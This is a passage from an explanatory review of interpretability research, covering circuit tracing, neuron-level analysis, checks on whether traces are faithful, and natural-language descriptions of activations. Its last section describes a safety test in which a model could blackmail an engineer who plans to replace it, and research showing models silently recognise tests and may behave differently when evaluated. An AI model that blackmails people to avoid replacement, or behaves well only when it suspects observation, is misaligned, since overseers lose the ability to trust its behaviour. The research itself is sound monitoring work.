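where I is the identity matrix. By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The choice of 80% is arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and it matters. For one invented acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a setting of 95% left 236.

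On many prompts, hundreds of nodes remain. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, then group features that seem to play the same role. The simplified diagrams in published papers show these groups, so they reflect a good deal of human judgement.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the whole procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have seen so many similar sentences in training that it linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin".

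The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated a group the team labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then jointly activated "say Austin". The shorter route skipped the intermediate step.

So far, the chain described only the replacement model. To test it on Haiku itself, the team suppressed one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. They had fixed the groups and labels before measuring any effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

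For the most telling test, the team first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" features where the "Texas" ones had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to give California's capital, because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". Swapping in places that are not American states also worked, though the new features sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

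This is much the same evidence as the ant swap gave for the spider question. The graph also shows what activated "Texas" and what "Texas" acted on. However, the swap does not show how much the longer route contributed to the original answer, because a strong enough intervention could override a shortcut that had contributed most to that answer.

The Dallas example is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that lets others draw these graphs for two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and a website, Neuronpedia, where people can explore them.

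### Could the model's own neurons do the job?

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and are imperfect, so avoiding them would help. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier researchers gave up on neurons too soon, partly because they measured the wrong values. Many had used the MLP's output, which goes into the residual stream, where individual coordinates need not mean anything. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear step. That step acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to use single neurons as units. Switching from MLP outputs to these neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller.

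They also switched to a better way of scoring neurons. It needs only one backward pass, a calculation that finds the gradients for all the internal states together, while the usual method took ten in their setup. They tested the scores on verb agreement, for example whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". To evaluate a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average value and calculated

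faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where each term is a logit difference and "nothing" means that all the neurons are at their averages. This has the same form as the recovered effect in patching. About 200 neurons scored close to 1, as good as the best results with features from sparse autoencoders. The measure compares only outputs, so it tests what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness.

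The team repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama. The software selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the ones from Haiku. Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing "Texas", for example, again produced other states' capitals. In more than half of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

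The same chain appeared in two models and with two kinds of unit, so "Texas" is less likely to have been an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons knowing which groups they hoped to find. Their method also freezes attention patterns, so it doesn't help with the Aunt Sally problem.

### The dispute over neurons

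In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find one of the original examples of superposition, in the image classifier InceptionV1, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. According to the essay, the classifier's last layers were hard to interpret because of ordinary design flaws. Fixing these flaws, without changing the classifier's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

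The essay extends this to language models. A neuron in a modern language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect others connected to it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

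Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and other researchers have objected to it. *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), a news summary, reports three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture.

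Goodfire published more evidence three weeks later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions in any one run depend mostly on a small fraction of strong activations. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with values simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

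This answers much of Potts's first complaint, at least for single neurons in one model. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because the other passages were random text, which would rarely resemble what a neuron responds to. The 73% is better evidence, because the simulated values had to work in place of the neuron's own values in the model. The sparsity result is an average, and a small average loss could hide large failures on rare inputs.

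Hilton's objection still holds, because knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing what the neurons compute together. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has over a hundred billion pairs of neurons. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be correct, because they measure different things, and Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still unclear. But tracing one output is a smaller task than understanding a whole model, and readable neurons help with it even if Hilton is right.

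### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the model instead of the units. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others.

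They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Performance on the task held up when they kept only the circuit, and fell severely when they deleted only the circuit.

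The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark, and another becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit also shows why the head attends to the opening mark, which attribution graphs leave out.

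Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then compares the average with a threshold. With invented numbers, one open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a flat list from a nested one. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which falls below the threshold. After tracing the circuit on a few examples, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, which nobody had tried. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

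A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison.

But nobody uses these models for real work. They are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. To partly address this, they trained sparse models linked to existing ordinary ones by "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The sparse model then serves as another kind of replacement model, though the results so far are preliminary.

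The three kinds of unit require quite different investments:

| Unit | What has to be trained first | Reported cost | Example of a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | A transcoder for each model | About 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion | Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| The model's own neurons | Nothing | One backward pass to score the neurons | Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B, with 257 neurons |
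| Parts of a weight-sparse model | A new model | About a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit | Closing a quotation mark, with 12 nodes and 9 edges |

The larger transcoder would occupy about 160 of these chips for a day, which a company can easily afford but many university groups can't. Researchers can then use it for any number of prompts. The sizes in the last column don't show which unit is best, because closing a quotation mark is much easier than recalling a state capital. An engineer who has to explain an answer from a model already in use can choose only from the first two rows. The engineer can also combine them by trying neurons first, which costs nothing, before paying for a transcoder.

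## How can a trace be tested, and how can it mislead?

Replacing the internal state for "Texas" with the one for "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, as the trace predicted. But a false trace can also lead to a correct prediction, so researchers test traces in several ways. They remove the states in the trace, or keep those states and suppress the rest. They use the trace to predict what the model will do with new inputs. They also run the same analysis on a system where there is nothing to find, to check for false positives.

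### Removing the named parts, or keeping only them

A necessity test removes the states identified in a trace and checks whether the output disappears. A sufficiency test removes everything else and checks whether the output remains. OpenAI's 12-node circuit for closing quotation marks passed both tests.

A part can pass a necessity test without doing the job described in the trace. Many transistors in the Atari chip were necessary for Donkey Kong only because they were necessary for every game, and a language model presumably has parts that it needs for any English sentence. A part that produced the output can also fail the test if a backup takes over when it is removed. Passing a sufficiency test does not show that every part of a circuit does something, because adding idle parts does not make the circuit fail.

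One way to test a trace is to compare removing the parts it names with removing random parts. Suppose that removing the 50 neurons named in a trace lowers a model's accuracy on some task from 95% to 40%. If removing 50 equally active neurons at random lowers accuracy to 45%, the first result is little evidence that the named neurons are special. If random removals leave accuracy at 93%, the named neurons matter far more than most. Repeating the removal on an unrelated task would then show whether they matter for this task in particular.

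### Finding explanations in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the likelihood that some would succeed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI research, where a method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The easiest such system to build is a network with random weights. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers,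 100 times over, and trained new probes each time. The probe results for the real BERT were indistinguishable from those for the random versions at every layer. A review's words carry a lot of information about its sentiment, and enough of it survives random layers for a probe to detect.

The same control gave a better result for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. There, the middle layers of the real BERT did beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat guessing. The comparison uses a simple formula:

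p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the control can take fairly little compute. It is also a weak test, since beating a random network shows only that the trace picks up something produced by training.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping its steps

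Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test a trace. The researcher writes a simple algorithm that the network might be following, matches each step to an internal state, and checks whether changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A natural algorithm checks separately whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers yes if both are true. Suppose a researcher thinks one of the model's internal states holds the result of the upper-bound check. An interchange intervention copies that state from the model's run on one question into its run on another. This is activation patching, except that the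 researcher first uses the algorithm to predict the resulting answer.

| Question being answered | Question the state comes from | Prediction if the state holds the upper check | Prediction if the state holds the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is $12 between $5 and $10? | Is $6 between $3 and $9? | Yes | Yes |
| Is $3 between $5 and $10? | Is $6 between $3 and $9? | No | Yes |

The correct answer to both questions in the left column is no. In the first row, the swap should make the model answer yes, because $12 is above the lower bound and the copied state indicates that the upper check succeeded. That result would be striking, but it would not distinguish the two hypotheses. The second row can distinguish them because $3 fails the lower check regardless of the upper one.

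Researchers run many such pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs where the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer / all pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance where the network stores the result of a step, and that result may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a direction in the activations such that swapping only the part of the activation along that direction produces the predicted answers as often as possible.

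### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A trace that captures the real mechanism should remain useful when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks whose mechanisms earlier work had at least partly identified. They changed details that should not matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, adding typos or translating names into another language. Then they tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong.

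The simplest version of their best method records the relevant internal state while the model answers a new question, then copies it into several familiar questions that the model gets right. If the model then gives the new answer to those questions, it probably reached that answer by its usual route, so the method predicts that the answer is correct. The scores below give the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

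| Basis for predicting whether the model is right about a price | Familiar format | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first few tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| A probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Swapping in the causal states | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar questions but lost most of its usefulness when the currency changed. Swapping in the causal states worked best for eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. This is good evidence that engineers can use a correct causal account to learn something about inputs they have not seen, which they often cannot do with a description of the old data.

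Someone must work out an algorithm before the method can be used. On familiar questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on mixed subjects, the method predicted mistakes no better than the model's confidence did. The mechanism behind answers to these questions is understood only roughly at best. Some states in early layers also had near-perfect interchange accuracy but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily, whether or not it then answers correctly. An engineer can therefore explain one step correctly and still not know when the model will fail.

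Other causal findings hold up less well. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat-formatted text but that did not generalise to ordinary web text.

### A replacement model that took another route

Researchers draw attribution graphs through a transcoder, a substitute that imitates the model's MLPs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that such a graph is first of all an explanation of the substitute. Researchers judge the substitute by whether its outputs match the original's, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so the two may work differently. The paper compares studying the substitute to studying a model organism, such as a mouse, to learn about another species.

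Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example where the substitute goes wrong. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Most numbers in the training data were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the right features, one for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side.

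Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the data. When it made up 5% of the examples, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised p and wrote out the answer for it:

contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Here p·x adds up the first three numbers in the list, and λ and b are constants that the transcoder learns. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. For the list p, the sum is 3, so the feature's value is 3 − 2 = 1 and it writes out (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is correct. For most other lists the sum is below 2 and the feature stays at zero. The right features would need three active units to handle p, while this feature needs only one. Training penalises active units, so it rewards the transcoder for memorising p, even though the original layer memorised nothing.

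A small change to the input shows the difference. The table gives only the first three numbers, and the transcoder's other features are assumed to stay at zero this close to p.

| Input | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

In the original, each output depends on one input, but in the transcoder, near p, all three outputs depend on all three inputs. An engineer who drew a graph for p would conclude that the model had memorised this input. The engineer also could not dismiss every feature of this kind, because real models memorise some of their training data.

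An intervention on the original model might not catch the mistake. To suppress the feature, the engineer would subtract p from the layer's output, leaving zeros, and everything downstream would change as the graph predicts. To catch the mistake, the engineer would have to change the layer's input and measure the original layer's output, as in the second row.

Olah suggests training the transcoder to match these responses too. They form a grid called the Jacobian, which records how fast each output changes with each input. In the toy model, penalising differences between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary. It's also unclear how often real transcoders have this problem. They have to match the model's state after every layer, so they have less room to diverge than a substitute that only has to match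 the final answer.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Copying only part of an activation can produce the expected output by a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that returns its input x. It has three internal states, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output through h₃. h₁ also changes with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

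Now suppose a researcher swaps the part of the activation that lies along a direction v, which mixes h₁ and h₂ equally:

patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v, where v = (1, 1, 0)/√2

Here h is the activation for the input 1, and h′ is the activation for the input 5.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

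The patched output is 5, as if v carried the network's input, but h₃, which does carry it, is still 1. The patch used the difference in h₁ to set h₂ to a value it never has in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, an early language model. They used unfinished sentences in which one named person gives something to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. As a check, they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, then tested whether the patch still worked. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

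Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as real facts about the network. They also show that the check can reject a correct answer. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is h₃ alone. Removing the part of it that cannot affect the output lowers the patched result from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject it. The misleading direction v gives 2.6 under the same calculation, so the correct direction does worse on the check than the misleading one. Rescaling the shortened directions to full length gives 5 for both, which does not distinguish them.

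Wu and colleagues also object that the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference between the two names. This measure counts a drop in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% as about half of the full effect, even though the model still gives the same name. The MLP direction scored 4% on interchange accuracy, while the residual stream direction scored about 70%. They therefore regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything.

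So the two sides roughly agree about which direction in GPT-2 to trust. Wu and colleagues are also right that the patched output shows how the network behaves, but it shows this for h₂ = 2. An engineer who asks what produced an ordinary answer wants to know how the network behaves when h₂ is 0.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

A newer check compares the effects of a learned direction and of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no learning, so it shows what the network itself passes through that place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that learned directions often have a larger effect than copying the whole state. On CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. The usual interpretation was that DAS had isolated the concept more cleanly.

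Their explanation is that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Suppose patching one part moves the answer by +3 and patching the rest moves it by −2. Patching the whole state then moves it by +1, and a method that looks for the largest effect will choose the part worth +3, even if that part represents the concept no better than the rest does.

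Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the objective used to train DAS. With the usual objective, which keeps rising as the effect grows, changing the learned direction had a much larger effect than changing the whole state just before the output. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models.

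They also found 4,630 places where copying the whole state had no clear effect on the answer. At 4,300 of them, the usual version of DAS found a direction that did affect the answer. Most of these effects were small, but a researcher who mapped them would mark many places that the network does not seem to use. DAS can also find effects in a model that has not been trained.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the MLP direction weakened the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened it, so comparing the two would have signalled a problem. The same comparison would not have signalled one in the toy network, because copying the whole state also gives exactly 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one.

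### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A trace can also pass every test because the tests are too weak to rule out rival traces. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted these rivals in networks small enough to try nearly every possibility. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 only when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

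They began with the usual procedure of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1", consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

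Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either. They tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to groups of neurons with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

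Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

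The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a new circuit. XOR is also unusually easy to match, since it has only four possible inputs apart from a little added noise. A language model's inputs are far more varied, which ought to rule out more competing circuits, but it also has far more neurons that could form them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

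*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a better experiment solves the problem. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal states, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Keeping only A or only B preserves the output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because the two are the same size and exactly alike.

| Experiment | Real network | Explanation with A only | Explanation with B only | Explanation with A and B |
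|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation that includes both states passes all three tests. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that passes their tests instead of choosing one.

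### How much of a model the traces cover

A sound method is of limited use if it works on few outputs. Anthropic's replacement model matched the original model on only half of a deliberately difficult set of tokens, and its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This is a problem for an engineer who has to explain one particular failure and so cannot choose a prompt with a clearer graph.

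*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with a replacement model matching a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 98.7% of tokens. But the test used only 50 prompts for each stage of one kind of task, and it included the easy cases, which Anthropic's test left out. The paper found no circuits that extract information in this small model, and it concludes from the high agreement that a poor replacement model can't be the reason. That conclusion seems too strong, because Olah's transcoder also gave the right output for p.

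Circuits that people can read often leave out much of the behaviour too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses work by Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that the circuit alone recovered about a fifth of the model's performance on the task. An interpretation of such a circuit may be correct but explain little of the other four fifths.

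### Does a model have one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trace can be right or wrong because a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on what its activations represent. Researchers can therefore test an account's explanatory faithfulness by comparing its steps with the model's activations, layer by layer, over a chosen range of inputs.

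They concede that the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and how much precision those readers need. They also concede that some networks may have memorised their answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. The whole project depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

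Rival accounts are still a problem under their definition. Someone has to decide which activations correspond to which step of an account before comparing them, and Méloux and colleagues found many ways to do this that fitted perfectly. The definition also compares states layer by layer, so Olah's transcoder would pass the test on the list p, where it gives the right output by the wrong mechanism inside a single layer. It would fail only if the test covered a range of inputs that included the lists around p.

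On the pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to help people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues describe this view as one possible response to their results, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts it. That paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers a chosen set of questions about the network. Once researchers have fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept and the way they measure errors, an explanation's performance is objective. Pragmatists give up the claim that one explanation is correct for all purposes. According to the paper, they still need controls when they test for usefulness, because a benchmark of useful results can also contain spurious ones. Researchers can still search for a true algorithm, on the paper's account, but they need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

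In practice, the two views often require the same experiments. A pragmatist who only wants to predict loan scores can use either the account with one internal state or the one with two, but an engineer who plans to set a state to zero needs to know which is right.

Some rival explanations may still predict the same result for every experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. Most of the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network, though, probably make different predictions. In each, different neurons are responsible for the computation, so, taken at face value, the explanations imply different results from disabling a given neuron.

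## Can internal states be put into words without inventing a story?

Researchers or AI agents wrote the labels in the traces so far, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", after studying the texts that activated each feature or neuron. Several newer methods turn an activation directly into words, which are much easier to read than an attribution graph. But a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, so it can presumably also write a plausible description of almost any activation. These methods therefore need the same scrutiny as a model's own explanations.

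### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Training a model to describe activations is hard because nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) get around this by training two language models together. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the reconstructor does well across many activations, the paragraphs must carry information about them.

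Both start out as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in the place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned step that turns its own last activation into an estimate. Training tries to reduce the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The expression ‖h − R(z)‖² adds up the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

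FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Without further training, a copy of the model writes nonsense when given a mid-layer activation in place of a word, so the team gives the verbaliser and the reconstructor a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. The team then trains the verbaliser to produce each list from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. Claude sees only the text, not the activations, so its lists are guesses. The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and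 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why the loss does not require truth

A made-up example shows what the loss leaves out. In it, one activation comes from a text about dogs and the other from a text about baking.

| Text | Activation | First verbaliser writes | Second verbaliser writes | Reconstruction in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | "About dogs" | "About baking" | (0.8, 0.2) |
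| Baking | (0, 1) | "About baking" | "About dogs" | (0.2, 0.8) |

The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each of the two activations. Each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. If each verbaliser has a reconstructor trained on its own descriptions, both get this score, even though everything the second one writes is false. The loss only requires different activations to get different descriptions that the reconstructor can decode.

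In practice, the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far in style keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying on the ordinary meaning of the text. These tests do not rule out the problem in the table, because "about baking" means the same in French, and the second reconstructor could still turn it into the activation for dogs.

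### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

The loss can't show that a description is right, so the team tested descriptions by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model finished with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

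The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

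This is decent evidence that the description captured a plan the output depended on. However, adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned. That would not explain a similar result on another prompt, where the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and neither word names the answer. A stricter version of the rhyme test failed on Opus 4.6, which did not change its rhyme when the researchers replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

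### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Developers can see this evaluation awareness when the model writes about it, but a model could also represent the situation as a test without mentioning it. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But a verbaliser's description of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

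Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement moved when the belief should have. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. They then tried three manipulations:

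- They compared tests with real use. Of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test.
- They added or subtracted a direction computed from prompts that told the model it was undergoing testing. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it.
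- They had Claude rewrite test questions to look more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone in a lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

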